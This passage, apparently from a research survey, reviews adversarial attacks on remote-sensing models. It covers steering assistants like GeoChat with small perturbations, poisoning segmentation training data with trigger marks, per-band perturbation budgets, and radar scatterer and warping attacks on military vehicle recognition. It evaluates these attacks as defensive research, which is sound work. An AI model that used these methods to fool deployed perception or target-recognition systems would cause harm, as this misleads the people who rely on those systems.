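| Clouds optimised on each retriever | CLIP ViT-B/32: 12.86 | RemoteCLIP: 8.57; GeoRSCLIP: 43.29 |
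| Labels changed by airflow pattern | CLIP ViT-B/32: 54.2 | RemoteCLIP: 50.6; GeoRSCLIP: 51.7 |
| Labels changed by stripe noise | CLIP ViT-B/32: 39.5 | RemoteCLIP: 41.3; GeoRSCLIP: 37.8 |

Remote-sensing training had no consistent effect on these models' robustness. GeoChat was slightly harder to steer than LLaVA-1.5 with the strongest attack but easier with nearly all the others. Most of the differences between CLIP and its two descendants were small and did not consistently favor either, though GeoRSCLIP's response to clouds differed greatly from CLIP's.

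That exception may arise partly because GeoRSCLIP recognises clouds well, since some of the captions it learned from presumably mention them. A model with this skill will retrieve texts about clouds when an attacker paints one in, which counts as a failure in this test. The forced labels in Fu and colleagues' classification test create the same problem, because a more capable model can appear more vulnerable whenever an attack succeeds by producing a particular answer.

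The choice of surrogate also distorts the comparisons. Su and colleagues argue that remote-sensing training increases sensitivity to their pattern, because it degraded RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP more than the other two models that weren't used to compute it. But both descend from CLIP, and they computed the pattern on a CLIP model of the same size, so shared weights would produce the same result. Su and colleagues also describe every model they attacked as an infrared version. If all of them went through similar infrared tuning, they may resemble one another more than the public versions do.

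A fair test would hold these things constant, for example by tuning two copies of LLaVA-1.5 on equal numbers of examples, one set with overhead images and the other without, and attacking both with perturbations computed on an unrelated encoder. That would measure the effect of tuning the language model. The larger question of whether an encoder trained only on overhead images would resist attacks computed on CLIP would remain open, because no assistant in these three papers is known to have such an encoder.

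## Experiments on multispectral and radar models

Prithvi and TerraMind accept bands that CLIP does not, so an attacker must decide how to handle each extra band. Researchers have attacked smaller models that use near-infrared, hyperspectral and radar images, but very rarely foundation models that use them.

### Setting a budget for each band

Sentinel-2 products usually store reflectance, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, as a whole number, with 10,000 representing 100 percent. A budget of 16/255 of that scale allows a change of about 627 units, or 6 percentage points of reflectance. Deep, clear water often reflects less than 2 percent of near-infrared light, so a change within the budget could be more than three times the signal. The same change would be minor over fresh snow, which reflects most visible light.

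The same fraction can also correspond to different changes in reflectance in different files. If software makes a display image by spreading reflectances of 0 to 3,000 over the 256 colour levels, 16 levels correspond to only 188 units. Two studies could both report a budget of 16/255 and allow reflectance changes that differ more than threefold.

A multispectral budget therefore needs a separate limit for each band *b*:

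$$|\delta_{p,b}|\le\varepsilon_b\quad\text{for every pixel }p$$

One reasonable choice is to limit the change in each band to a fixed fraction of that band's standard deviation over many images. If the fraction is one tenth, a band with a standard deviation of 1,500 units can change by up to 150, and one with a standard deviation of 400 can change by up to 40. Encoders usually divide each band by its standard deviation before the first layer, so this rule gives every band the same limit in the encoder's input.

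Radar files often store echo strength in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which adding a fixed amount multiplies the signal by a fixed factor. On a scale from −25 to 0 decibels, a perturbation of 16/255 of the range is about 1.6 decibels, enough to raise the echo's power by more than 40 percent. The same fraction of a linear scale would overwhelm the weak echo from calm water but hardly affect the strong one from a building.

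These limits control only the size of a change. Healthy leaves reflect little red light and a lot of near-infrared, so a perturbation that raises red and lowers near-infrared may produce a spectrum that no real material has. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018) suggested ruling out such spectra with databases of measured material spectra and models of how materials mix.

*Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021) applied a constraint of this kind. It restricted each altered pixel **p** to a mixture of the measured spectra **c** of available paints:

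$$\mathbf{p}=\sum_k a_k\mathbf{c}_k,\qquad a_k\ge 0,\qquad \sum_k a_k=1$$

The attack misled the detector in digital tests, but using all the multispectral bands seemed to protect it well. This may be because a mixture that imitates cloud in a few bands will probably not match it in the others. Someone who edits the image file isn't limited to spectra that real materials can produce, but an impossible spectrum might be easy to detect.

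### What a three-band surrogate leaves out

The first layer of a vision transformer has a separate block of weights for each band. For one patch, it computes

$$t=c+\sum_b W_b\,x_b$$

where *x* holds the patch's values in band *b*, *c* is a constant and *t* is the resulting token. The gradient for a band depends on that band's weights. CLIP has weights for red, green and blue only, so it gives the attacker no gradient for near-infrared.

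An attacker could perturb three bands and leave the others unchanged. If the model were equally sensitive to every band, perturbing three of Prithvi's six would raise the loss about half as much as perturbing all six. For a model that reads all 13 Sentinel-2 bands, perturbing three would raise the loss about 23 percent as much. Real models are unlikely to weight their bands equally, so these figures only illustrate how leaving bands unchanged weakens the attack.

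Another option is to copy the red perturbation into the near-infrared band. This is less arbitrary for models whose near-infrared weights start as copies of their red weights, as in *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2023). Before training, such a model responds to a pattern in either band in the same way. Training then changes the weights, and Godfrey and colleagues did not test how well a copied perturbation would work afterwards.

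The missing bands are an obstacle mainly for an attacker who has only a model trained on photographs, since an attacker with access to the victim's encoder can compute gradients for every band it takes as input.

### Adding near-infrared to a colour model

Godfrey and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory studied how convolutional networks use near-infrared alongside the three colour bands. They compared two ways to combine the inputs. In early fusion, one network receives a four-band image. In late fusion, separate networks process the colour bands and near-infrared, and a shared head receives both sets of features.

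To find out how much a model relied on a band, they replaced that band with the same band from another, randomly chosen image. They then measured the relative loss of accuracy, called the perceptual score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{accuracy with the band shuffled}}{\text{accuracy}}$$

If shuffling near-infrared lowered a model's accuracy from 92 to 69 percent, for example, the score would be 0.25.

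The first task was to classify about 14,700 satellite images of aircraft into five types. Colour-only, near-infrared-only, early-fusion and late-fusion models all scored between 91.8 and 92.5 percent, but early fusion relied more on colour and late fusion more on near-infrared. Godfrey and colleagues suggest this is because colour makes up three of the four input bands in early fusion, but only half of the features that reach the head in late fusion.

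The results on the second task, labelling every pixel of city scenes, do not fit that explanation. Both designs relied more on colour, late fusion even more than early fusion. The experiment included only one segmentation model of each design, so some of the difference may be chance. Still, an attacker evidently cannot tell which band to alter from a model's accuracy and number of bands.

#### Poisoned training data

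The same group also tested data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the images used to train a model rather than those it receives after training. In *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations and data poisoning*, Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) altered 10 percent of the training images for city-scene models.

Two versions of the attack added a black line or square to an image and relabelled its foliage as building. A model trained on such images should make the same mistake whenever the mark appears. The third version kept the labels but replaced the pixels of buildings with a picture of foliage, so that the model would learn to label that texture as building. The table gives the percentage of attacked pixels that each model labelled as building.

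| Input and design | Black line | Black square | Foliage texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared only | 92.1 | 92.8 | 88.9 |
| Colour only | 92.4 | 93.1 | 90.5 |
| Both, early fusion | 93.2 | 93.2 | 90.1 |
| Both, late fusion | 93.7 | 92.8 | 91.1 |

Every model was vulnerable, and the extra band gave no useful protection. Bishoff and colleagues conclude that it reduces robustness, because a fusion model has the highest rate in each column. But the models differ by at most 2.2 points, the colour-only model did worse than one of the two fusion designs against the square and the texture, and they report no repeated runs for these rates. The safer reading is that the number of bands made little difference.

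The models' performance on clean images gave users no sign of the poisoning. Models poisoned with the line or square had higher overlap scores on these images than the unpoisoned models, and those poisoned with the texture scored about the same.

#### Snow and haze

The extra band did help against simulated weather. Fresh snow reflects nearly all visible light but only about 60 percent of near-infrared, so Bishoff and colleagues made their artificial snow 40 percent dimmer in the near-infrared band. They also made the haze weaker in that band, because near-infrared light passes through haze more easily. The table gives the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over five severity levels for snow and haze.

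| Input and design | Clean | Snow | Haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared only | 75.7 | 60 | 67 |
| Colour only | 76.1 | 46 | 47 |
| Both, early fusion | 76.9 | 65 | 61 |
| Both, late fusion | 76.4 | 50 | 53 |

The early-fusion model lost about half as much performance as the colour-only model. The near-infrared model also did well, but it was tested under a milder disturbance than the others. When Godfrey and colleagues averaged over 15 kinds of corruption, including noise and blur, the near-infrared segmentation model lost more performance than any of the others.

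An extra band helps most when a disturbance leaves that band relatively unaffected. Snow and haze do this for physical reasons, but an attacker who can edit every band has no reason to leave the one the model needs unchanged.

### Transfer between hyperspectral classifiers

Hyperspectral sensors divide light into dozens or hundreds of narrow bands, which gives an attacker many more values to change. A window of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values with three bands and 49,152 with 48 bands. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes attacks as a more serious threat to hyperspectral classifiers for this reason and because labelled training data are scarce.

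*Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well attacks transfer between five convolutional networks. One of its three datasets shows the area around the University of Houston in 48 bands, with 20 land-cover classes.

Their attack divides the image into a 3×3 grid and the bands into three groups, giving 27 blocks. It applies a random change to each block, such as a flip, a shift or added noise, and averages the gradient over ten versions of the image. Like the shuffling in GeoThreat, this should help the perturbation transfer. A second part of the loss pushes the network's intermediate features away from their clean values, with more weight on the features that vary most across the image.

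The table gives accuracy on the Houston images when ResNet-18 was the surrogate. The figures for the four victim networks are averaged. Without an attack, all five networks scored between 98.4 and 98.7 percent. If the band values run from 0 to 1, the two budgets equal about 2.6 and 7.7 levels out of 255.

| Attack | ResNet-18, budget 0.01 | Other networks, budget 0.01 | ResNet-18, budget 0.03 | Other networks, budget 0.03 |
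|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 29.7% | 93.6% | 19.2% | 60.3% |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 10.6% | 92.4% | 1.8% | 54.9% |
| The same, with changes to spatial blocks | 15.5% | 83.4% | 2.7% | 36.9% |
| Liu and colleagues' full attack | 25.2% | 79.0% | 9.1% | 34.4% |

Tripling the perturbation budget improved transfer more than any change of attack method. The attack with momentum lowered the other networks' accuracy by about 6 points at the smaller budget and 44 at the larger one. This supports the earlier explanation that attacks transferred weakly between change-detection models because the perturbation limit was small. That limit, 2 levels out of 255, was slightly below the smaller budget here.

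Most of the benefit from random changes came from dividing the image spatially, which an older method already did. Dividing the bands into groups and adding the feature loss together lowered the other networks' accuracy by a further 4.3 points at the smaller budget and 2.5 at the larger one, so the spectral part of the method added little, at least on this dataset.

An accuracy of 34 percent also overstates how well the four victim models still performed, because some classes are much more common than others. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 100 for perfect agreement, fell to between 3 and 9.

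In these experiments, the surrogate and victim models took the same 48 bands as input and were trained on the same dataset. The attack would be harder for someone who has only a three-band model or a model trained on data from another sensor.

### Why radar images differ

A radar satellite combines the echoes of its pulses according to both strength and phase, the position of each wave in its cycle. Many small surfaces contribute to one pixel. If echo *k* has strength *a* and phase φ, the pixel's intensity is

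$$I=\Big|\sum_k a_k e^{i\varphi_k}\Big|^2$$

Two radar echoes of amplitude 1 give an intensity of 4 when their waves line up and 0 when they are opposed. This interference makes even a uniform field look grainy, an effect called speckle. Speckle is multiplicative, so brighter areas fluctuate more.

A solid object's radar echo spreads over neighbouring pixels in a pattern that depends on the object's shape and on how the radar forms the image. Projected gradient descent might brighten one pixel, darken the next and brighten the one after that, which may be a pattern no arrangement of real objects could produce. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, add that very small perturbations may not survive noise and filtering between the sensor and the classifier.

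This restricts an attacker who can change only the scene, but not one who can edit the finished image. Such an edit may not need to look natural, because people find radar images hard to interpret. *ARMOR* (2026), which trains radar classifiers on attacked images, argues that the noise and low contrast of radar images make these classifiers more sensitive to perturbations than classifiers for optical images.

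### Attacks on radar target recognition

Nearly all this work uses one dataset, MSTAR, which the US military released for research on recognising vehicles. It has ten types of vehicle, and the common version contains 2,747 training and 2,425 test images. Each image shows one vehicle, usually on grass, so results may not carry over to satellite images of towns or harbours.

#### Modelled scatterers

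Peng and colleagues replaced pixel noise with "adversarial scatterers", small artificial echoes from a standard model of radar scattering. Seven numbers describe each scatterer, including its strength, location, length and orientation. The attack adjusts these numbers, Θ, to raise the classifier's loss:

$$\max_{\Theta}\ L\big(f(x+I(\Theta)),\,y\big)$$

Here *x* is a measured image of a vehicle and *I*(Θ) is the image of the simulated echoes. The attacker controls only a few numbers for each scatterer, so every perturbation has the spread-out form of a radar echo.

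The test used 1,000 images that all eight networks had originally classified correctly. When the attacker had access to the classifier, perturbations with one scatterer fooled the networks on an average of 53.7 percent of images. Two scatterers raised the rate to 77.1 percent and three to 87.2 percent. The perturbations were much less effective when transferred to other networks. Those with three scatterers computed on VGG11 fooled the other seven networks 33.0 percent of the time on average.

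Peng and colleagues added artificial echoes to real vehicle images by summing brightness values. They argue that this is equivalent to adding the radar signals, but that is true only for images that keep the phase. In a real radar, a new echo can partly cancel an existing one and make a pixel darker, which cannot happen when brightness values are summed.

#### SAIPAS

A scatterer tuned to one image may fail when the radar's viewing direction changes. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) searched for one arrangement of reflectors per vehicle type that would work from any direction. They simulated how each reflector's echo changes with the viewing angle, processed the simulated signal as a radar system would, and added the result to measured MSTAR images.

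With four reflectors and full access to AConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, the attack succeeded on 69.1 percent of the images that the network had classified correctly. Random arrangements that were also visible from every side succeeded on only 7.4 percent, so adding bright spots does not by itself explain the attack's success.

Knowing the exact viewing direction made the attack far easier, with success rates as high as 99.2 percent. In that test, Lemeire and colleagues tuned and evaluated the attack on the same image, as they say earlier studies did. High success rates from such studies are therefore weak evidence that an attack would work when the attacker does not know where the radar will be.

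The 69.1 percent figure is probably still optimistic because the tests included images from the classifier's training set. MSTAR also stores brightness on a relative scale, so Lemeire and colleagues had to assume how bright a reflector would look beside a vehicle. They found no physical demonstration of a radar attack, in flight tests or otherwise.

#### SRAW

*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) warps the image instead of adding anything to it. The method places nine control points on the image and uses the classifier's gradient to move them. The central point, over the vehicle, is allowed to move less than the eight in the background, because Zhang and colleagues believe radar classifiers rely too much on the ground around a vehicle.

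With full access to each of eight networks, including transformers, SRAW succeeded on an average of 78.62 percent of images. Projected gradient descent reached 72.95 percent and the single-step attack 69.75 percent. This comparison may overstate SRAW's advantage, because the competing attacks may not have been run at full strength. Repeated steps normally do far better than a single step when the attacker has full access, but here projected gradient descent, which uses repeated steps, led by only about three percentage points.

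SRAW works entirely on finished image files. Zhang and colleagues say that reproducing the bending physically remains challenging.

| Attack | Change to the image | What was real and what was simulated | Success with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues (2022) | One, two or three scatterers, tuned to each image | Measured vehicles, simulated echoes | 53.7%, 77.1% and 87.2%, averaged over eight networks |
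| SAIPAS (2025) | Four reflectors, one arrangement per vehicle type | Measured vehicles, simulated echoes and signal processing | 69.1% on one network |
| SRAW (2026) | Bending of the whole image | Measured vehicles, digital editing only | 78.62%, averaged over eight networks |

These rates do not rank the attacks, because SAIPAS has to work from many directions while the other two can fit each image separately.

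#### Transfer between radar models

The 2022 survey reports that attacks on radar images tend to transfer between models more readily than attacks on optical images. In SAIPAS, for example, an arrangement computed on AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9 percent of the time, more often than it fooled AConvNet itself. AlexNet is an older network for photographs that had also been trained on MSTAR.

Attacks transfer more easily in the usual test than they would in practice. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) points out that researchers usually train the surrogate on the victim's own training data. Military radar data are often secret, so a real attacker might have to use simulated images or another sensor's data. Shared training data cannot fully explain how well attacks transfer, though, as the weak transfer between the change-detection models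 showed.

### SARATR-X and the untested encoders

*SARATR-X* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) brings radar target recognition closer to the foundation models in this field. It is a masked-image model pretrained on about 180,000 unlabelled radar images of vehicles, ships, aircraft and other objects from 14 datasets. It predicts gradient features at several scales rather than raw pixels, because predicting pixels would reward it for copying speckle. These features describe how brightness changes from one area to the next, so they follow the outlines of objects.

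SARATR-X was pretrained on ImageNet photographs and then on radar images. It may keep some sensitivities from the first stage, but because radar training changed its weights, it should be less exposed to attacks computed on photograph models than an encoder with frozen photograph weights. Li and colleagues released the weights, so an attacker could also compute a perturbation directly on SARATR-X.

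The SARATR-X paper describes the model as performing well under "robustness settings", which are three standard variations of MSTAR rather than adversarial tests. Each has four classes. One changes the radar's downward viewing angle, another the vehicle's configuration, and the third the vehicle's version. With one labelled example per class, SARATR-X scored 93.4, 65.0 and 65.3 percent on them, compared with 62.1, 62.8 and 53.5 percent for the best earlier methods in the comparison.

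Those gains are useful to someone with few labels and no control over the viewing angle. They do not measure resistance to attack, because nobody chose the variations to make the model fail. A radar encoder could handle all three variations and still fail under attack, just as DINOv2 withstood JPEG compression but not adversarial perturbations.

Brief searches by model name in December 2026 found no study devoted to adversarial attacks on SARATR-X, Prithvi, TerraMind, Clay, DOFA, CROMA or Galileo. The last three encode data from several sensors. The searches may have missed work that describes the models in other terms. They did not cover AlphaEarth, but its weights are private, so outsiders could not run a white-box test on it.

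The one partial exception is the single-step attack on a frozen TerraMind in *DARN*. *DARN* proposes a new head that adjusts its settings to the difficulty of each image. All its experiments use TerraMind as the encoder, so they can compare the robustness of different heads but not of different encoders. A single-step attack is also a weak test, as Mei and colleagues' results for aerial-image classifiers showed.

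*REOBench* applies natural corruption to high-resolution optical images, so it does not test adversarial attacks on multispectral or radar models either. That these foundation models are vulnerable is therefore an inference from results on other encoders. The inference is strong when the attacker has the same public weights as the target model, because training on more bands does not by itself limit how far a perturbation can move the embedding.

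### Whether a second sensor protects a model

Combining optical and radar images could make a system harder to fool, because an attacker who alters one leaves the other intact. Evidence from naturally occurring errors supports this idea. *Self-supervised SAR-optical Data Fusion and Land-cover Mapping using Sentinel-1/-2 Images* (2021) found that clouds caused errors in land-cover maps made from optical images, and that adding radar greatly reduced these errors. The benefit varied by land type. With a simple classifier, the score for grassland rose from 67.2 to 74.5 percent, while the score for cropland fell slightly, from 81.4 to 80.0 percent.

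A model can also come to depend on having both sensors. *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical--SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports that a design for handling missing data improved detection by up to 41.6 points when one sensor was absent. Gains that large suggest that some ordinary fusion models perform poorly when a sensor is missing, even without an attacker.

For attacks on a single sensor, the relevant measure is the most damage a perturbation to that one input can do:

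$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x_{\text{optical}}+\delta,\;x_{\text{radar}}),\,y\big)$$

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) found that standard fusion models were vulnerable to attacks on a single input, even when most of their inputs were clean.

The most direct test on overhead images comes from Armory, a software toolkit for evaluating attacks and defences. The test used a patch, a small area in which the attacker can change the pixels freely, against a classifier that combines optical and radar images from the So2Sat dataset. Armory's *So2Sat Multimodal Image Classification Baseline Evaluation* reports that accuracy fell from 58.3 percent to zero when the patch covered 5 percent of the optical image. A patch of the same relative size on the radar image, with the optical image unchanged, also reduced accuracy to zero. A version of the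 classifier with a defence did no better under attack.

This is strong evidence against the general claim, because the attack turned every correct answer in 1,000 test images into a wrong one despite the clean sensor. It is more limited evidence about real systems, because the classifier was wrong on more than 40% of images before the attack, and a digital patch on a radar image may not match anything a real object could reflect.

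With a linear head, clean radar features can fail to offset an attack on the optical features. Suppose each sensor's features add 0.3 to the lead of "airfield" over "farmland", for a total of 0.6. If an attack changes the optical contribution from 0.3 to −0.5, the total becomes −0.2 and the answer changes to "farmland". The radar contribution is still 0.3, but the head adds the two contributions without limiting the size of either. If the head capped each sensor's contribution at 0.3 in either direction, the total would be zero, and a third, clean sensor favoring "airfield" would make the answer correct.

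An attacker can also choose the weaker input. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) attacked one input at a time in other kinds of multimodal models and found that some inputs were much more vulnerable than others. Adding a sensor could therefore give an attacker an easier target than the original one. An attacker is also not always limited to one sensor. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes driving research in which a single object fooled both a camera and a laser scanner.

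Fusion should help more when the attacker knows less about the victim model. A perturbation computed on CLIP covers only the visible bands and isn't tailored to how the victim uses radar, so the clean radar features have a better chance of outweighing it. The weather and cloud-detector results are consistent with this, since physical limits in both cases kept the disturbance from affecting every band equally. This does not protect a public fusion model from an attacker who can download it.

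#### When both sensors share an encoder

The argument for a second sensor is weakest when both inputs pass through one encoder. TerraMind was trained on aligned optical and radar images, and *Fusion of Foundation Models* lists DOFA and SSL4EO among encoders trained on a mixture of the two. If a transformer processes both images together, attention can pass information from optical tokens to radar tokens, so a change to the optical image can alter the radar features even though the radar pixels are clean.

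We found no published test of this case for any of these encoders, but in the similar change-detection experiments, altering one date's image also damaged the predictions for the other. Two separate encoders would keep the clean features intact until they reached the head, although Armory's result shows that this may not be enough if the head combines the two encoders' features badly.

Joint training could also help, because a model trained to work with one sensor missing might learn to rely on the other when an input looks unreliable. But this training does not necessarily prepare a model for attacks. Missing data are easy to recognise, while an attacked image can look normal and still produce a confident, wrong embedding.

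TerraMind can generate a missing kind of data, which adds a further risk. If a system has no radar image and generates one from an attacked optical image, the generated image is not independent evidence and may repeat the error that the attacker put into the optical one.

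## What tests with cloud, noise and blur can show

Researchers have tested geospatial foundation models on degraded images far more often than on attacked ones. SatMAE, Prithvi and TerraMind all have published scores under simulated noise and blur, but these scores are a limited substitute for the missing attack results. A model that fails under random noise will also fail under attack, but one that performs well under noise may still be easy to attack.

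### Twelve corruptions and six tasks

The broadest of these tests, *REOBench*, applies twelve corruptions at five severities to high-resolution optical images. Three simulate weather and light (cloud, haze and altered brightness), and six simulate sensor or transmission faults (two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, missing strips and heavy JPEG compression). The other three rotate, rescale or shift the image. The benchmark tests models on scene classification, segmentation, object detection, captioning, question answering and locating an object from a description. It omits rotation, rescaling and shifting from the three tasks that involve language, because they can change the image's content.

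The benchmark measures robustness as the average loss of performance over the *K* corruptions:

$$\Delta=\Pr[f(x)=y]-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Pr[f(c_k(x))=y]$$

Here $c_k(x)$ is the image after corruption *k*. GeoChat, for example, classified 65.85 percent of clean scenes correctly and an average of 61.72 percent of corrupted ones, a loss of 4.13 points. The table gives the range of scores and losses within each family of models.

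| Task | Family | Clean score | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene classification | Masked image | 72 to 91 | 12 to 29 |
| Scene classification | Image-text | 66 to 97 | 5 to 8 |
| Scene classification | Assistants | 66 to 88 | 4 to 5 |
| Segmentation | Masked image | 60 to 70 | 9 to 10 |
| Segmentation | Image-text | 50 to 57 | 5 to 8 |
| Object detection | Masked image | 62 to 71 | 5 to 8 |
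| Object detection | Image-text | 60 to 70 | 5 to 6 |

The masked-image models do far worse than the image-text models in classification, but the gap narrows in segmentation and almost closes in detection. The masked-image models also have the best segmentation scores on clean images. Two of them, Scale-MAE and RVSA, still average about 60 on corrupted images, which is higher than any image-text model scores on clean ones. Either would therefore be a better choice for outlining buildings, even though corruption lowers their scores more.

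*REOBench* suggests that matching images to captions teaches a model about meaning, while reconstructing pixels makes it sensitive to local detail. That is plausible, but the model families also differ in their pretraining data. The image-text models build on CLIP's vast pretraining data, and *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that only more training data brought broad gains on naturally occurring changes in images, and that these gains were small and inconsistent. The heads also differ between tasks. Classification used a single linear layer, while segmentation and detection used much larger heads that take features from four depths of the encoder.

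A model's average loss can hide a severe weakness. The larger GeoRSCLIP loses 5.6 points on average, but it loses 26 under motion blur and almost nothing when the image is rotated. A small loss may also mean that a model's answers depend little on the image. LHRS-Bot, one of the assistants, answered 35.72 percent of questions correctly on clean images and exactly the same share under seven of the nine corruptions.

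The final version of *REOBench*, published at NeurIPS 2025, reports losses from under 1 to over 25 percent. According to the conference presentation, these losses are percentages of the score on clean images, combined corruptions do more damage than single ones, and multispectral models are also brittle.

### Rankings that change with the corruption

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 frozen encoders under cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Eight were geospatial models (including Prithvi, TerraMind and Clay), seven were trained on everyday photographs, and one was a baseline of random filters. On clean classification images, the two trained groups had nearly equal average accuracies of 84.7 and 83.9 percent.

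To test whether the best encoder on clean images stays the best on degraded ones, the study compared rankings of 16 encoders using Kendall's τ. It is 1 when two rankings order every pair of encoders the same way, 0 when they agree on half the pairs and −1 when they disagree on all of them. Between clean images and the third of five grades of cloud, τ for accuracy was 0.39, so about 70 percent of pairs kept their order. For the same grade of sensor noise it was 0.05, barely above the 0 expected from a random ordering. Each value is imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but agreement declined as cloud, noise and blur became more severe.

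The study mainly examines calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 percent of the time when its confidence is 80 percent. On clean images the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 to 4 points in both groups. Under the third grade of cloud it was 40 points for the geospatial encoders and 24 for the others, nearly always because the models were too confident. Discarding the least confident tenth of answers, a common precaution, brought almost no improvement under severe corruption. Users who rely on low confidence to identify damaged images will therefore miss many errors.

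Lehmann and colleagues also found that corruption changed the arrangement of embeddings less in the geospatial encoders than in encoders trained on photographs. On a scale where 1 means no change, the geospatial encoders scored about 0.82 and the photograph encoders 0.61. The geospatial encoders still lost just as much accuracy, although the linear-head argument suggests that a stable embedding should be a good sign. The measurement covers only the corruptions tested, so it does not show how far an attacker could move the embedding. The two groups also differ in architecture and training methods, so the data cannot show that satellite pretraining caused the overconfidence.

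The results depend heavily on the chosen severity. Motion blur did the most harm in the earlier *REOBench* and the least in this study, where average accuracy at the third severity grade fell from 84 percent to 66 under blur, 34 under cloud and 15 under noise. At the fifth grade the clouds cover the whole image, so a claim that a model is "robust to cloud" means little unless it specifies the amount of cloud.

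In *RSPDBench*, Faruk, Reza and colleagues (2026) criticise the earlier benchmark for using severity levels with no link to real sensors. They took their own levels from the published specifications of Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8. For instance, they test brightness errors of 3, 8 and 15 percent, the mildest of which corresponds to the calibration accuracy that the satellites aim for or must meet. The models most robust to a loss of resolution tended to be the least robust to brightness errors. When the task was mapping burnt land, coarser images lowered the scores of two DINOv3 encoders but raised the score of another model, RAMEN.

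A chain of defects sometimes did much more damage than any one of them alone, lowering performance by up to 38 percentage points more than the most harmful defect in the chain. Testing corruptions one at a time can therefore miss the worst case even for natural damage, and these tests did not search for it.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

An attacker does search for it. Consider only the images that a model labels correctly, and let *q(x)* be the share of random corruptions that make it mislabel image *x*. A corruption test measures the average of *q*, whereas an attack succeeds if even one perturbation within the budget works:

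$$\text{average loss}=\mathbb{E}_x[q(x)]$$

$$\text{worst-case loss}=\Pr_x\big[\text{some }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\text{ gives }f(x+\delta)\ne y\big]$$

If all the random corruptions stay within the budget, the average loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss. The corruption test then gives a minimum for the damage an attacker can do. It gives no maximum. What a small average does limit is the number of images that fail often:

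$$\Pr_x[q(x)\ge t]\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_x[q(x)]}{t}$$

If the average loss is 5 percent, at most half the images can fail under a tenth or more of the corruptions. This limit is the average loss divided by *t*, the minimum share of corruptions under which an image fails. When *t* is one millionth, the limit is 50,000, which is useless because a probability never exceeds 1. Every image could therefore have one perturbation in a million that fools the model, and gradients help an attacker find it without trying them all.

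A linear model puts a number on the earlier point that random noise largely cancels itself out. Let each of the *d* values in an image have a weight $w_i$, so that a perturbation changes the correct class's lead by the sum of $w_i\delta_i$. Random noise that moves every value up or down by ε typically changes the lead by the first amount below, and an attacker who picks each direction can change it by the second:

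$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

In a linear classifier whose weights are equal in size, an attack can shift the score √*d* times as far as random noise of the same size typically does, where *d* is the number of values in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the ratio is about 388. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.3 on every image and an attacker can shift that lead by 3. Noise of the same size typically shifts it by less than 0.01, so practically no images fail under noise, but all of them fail under attack. Real networks aren't linear, and the ratio is smaller when a few pixels carry most of the weight, but the average loss can't be used to tell whether a network's ratio is large or small.

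Most natural corruptions exceed the usual budgets for adversarial perturbations. Cloud changes many pixels far more than these budgets allow, so a model could fail on cloudy images and still withstand small perturbations. Gaussian noise comes closest to a fair comparison with adversarial perturbations. *REOBench* uses noise with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.08 of the full pixel range, or about 10 to 20 levels in an 8-bit image.

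At that size, noise sharply reduced the classification accuracy of some masked-image models. RVSA's accuracy fell from 84.60 to 32.51 percent and Scale-MAE's from 75.75 to 46.31 percent. The comparison is rough because some of the noise exceeds 16 levels, but deliberately chosen changes of this size should do at least as much harm as random ones. This is probably the most direct published sign that these two encoders would be easy to attack.

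### Good corruption scores and successful attacks

Image-text models and assistants that do well on the same test can still be vulnerable to the attacks in the earlier sections. GeoChat lost 3.5 points under *REOBench*'s Gaussian noise, but perturbations of at most 16 levels made it describe a scene of the attacker's choosing about three times in four. The smaller GeoRSCLIP lost less than one point under simulated cloud, but clouds that an attacker had optimised put weather texts in its top five results for 43 percent of queries.

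The figures in each pair measure different tasks, so subtracting one from the other is not meaningful. They show that the same models can handle ordinary degradation and still fail when someone deliberately searches for input changes that cause errors. The family's advantage in the benchmark is still useful to someone who works with hazy images.

Almost no geospatial foundation model has been tested with both adversarial attacks and degraded images. Lehmann and colleagues audited 152 papers that introduce such models and name only one that reports adversarial attacks, *HyperSIGMA* (2024). *HyperSIGMA* tests its hyperspectral model on Indian Pines, a standard test dataset, using the single-step method, projected gradient descent and degraded images. It concludes that the model is robust to both the attacks and the degradation.

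The attack budget was 0.1, or about 25 levels out of 255 if the pixel values run from 0 to 1. It would be unusual for a model to withstand projected gradient descent at that size, because the attack readily defeated the aerial-image classifiers and change-detection models. The experiment is worth repeating with stronger attacks and more datasets. Until then, the result is weak evidence that pretraining on hyperspectral images protects a model.

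### Training against realistic variation

Developers can also train models to handle degraded inputs. In *RemoteShield*, Min, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on images covered with synthetic cloud and fog, and on questions that a language model had reworded as casual speech, rambling requests, terse notes or urgent messages.

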